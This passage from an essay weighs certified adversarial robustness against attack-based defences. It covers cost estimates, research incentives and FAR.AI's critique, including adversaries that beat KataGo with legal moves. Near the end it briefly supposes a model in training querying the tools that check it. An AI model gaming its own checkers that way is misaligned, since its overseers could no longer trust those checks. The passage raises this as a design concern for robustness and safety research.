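The choice is closer for an operator who wants the lowest average cost. The certified network is sure to have a lower average cost only if the EDAC network's true robust accuracy is below 54.6%, meaning that known attacks overstate it by about 18 points. If the operator considers only the two extremes in the table and uses the limit of 557 for the certified network, the chance of a completely successful new attack must exceed about 25% for the certified network to have the lower average cost. That chance seems high for a PGD-like method with a good record, but it would be reasonable to fear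 for a new defence that few people have tried to break.

Giving more weight to errors on altered images favours the certified network, but even if those were the only errors that mattered, the required chance would still be about 11%, because the EDAC network also does better against known attacks. If all errors count equally, the certified network can make fewer total errors only if the adversary alters at least 14% of the images, so certification is not worth it when attacks are rare.

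On MNIST at 0.1, by contrast, a chance of about 1% is enough to justify the TAPS network under the original assumptions, because the guarantee lowers clean accuracy by less than half a point.

These figures apply only if new images resemble the test set and the adversary stays within the budget. Since researchers often tune certified networks on test images, a cautious operator would measure certified accuracy again on fresh data. The operator needs to do this only once before deployment, so slow verification does not rule the method out.

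### Why research follows the same pattern

The incentives that favour attacks in practice also shape research. Researchers can test a new attack-based method with a public tool and compare it with a long leaderboard. If they develop a certified training method instead, they have to tune it, run a specialist verifier for days and retune older methods for a fair comparison. Kaulen and colleagues warn that the computation needed for fair evaluation may restrict the field to groups with large computing facilities.

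The benchmarks stay small for the same reason. Most comparisons of l-infinity certified training use MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and a single seven-layer architecture. Someone working with a modern image model, let alone a language model, can learn little from these results about whether the method would work. As a result, fewer people use certified training, and there is less pressure to build better tools for it.

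Some people concerned with AI safety doubt that robustness to small input changes deserves more effort. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that the area was already crowded and had made only modest progress. It said that image classification was a poor stand-in for the advanced systems that safety researchers worry about, and that changes of small norm were a limited model of what an adversary can do. It also pointed to the loss of accuracy. DensePure, then a leading smoothing method, had 84% clean accuracy on ImageNet, a level that ordinary networks had reached four years earlier.

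FAR.AI's main example is an adversary its researchers trained to beat the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97% of games against a superhuman version of the program. A later adversary won 76% even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Both adversaries won by playing legal moves rather than by making tiny changes to KataGo's input, so a proof that its evaluation stays the same under such changes would not have prevented these defeats.

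This is a strong objection to treating small-norm certificates as a general answer to AI safety. It is a weaker argument for heuristics, since training on small-norm attacks has the same limitation. One advantage of attacks is that researchers can run them where nobody has defined a perturbation set, as FAR.AI did in Go. Christiano's specification problem is an obstacle to doing the same with proofs.

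One direction FAR.AI considered underexplored was adversarial training for limited guarantees, such as avoiding catastrophic outcomes while tolerating harmless mistakes. It was most enthusiastic about alignment methods that still work when some of the models involved are vulnerable, for example by preventing a model in training from querying the tools that check it. In early 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI, it made a subjective estimate of a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI and a 35% chance that nobody ever would.
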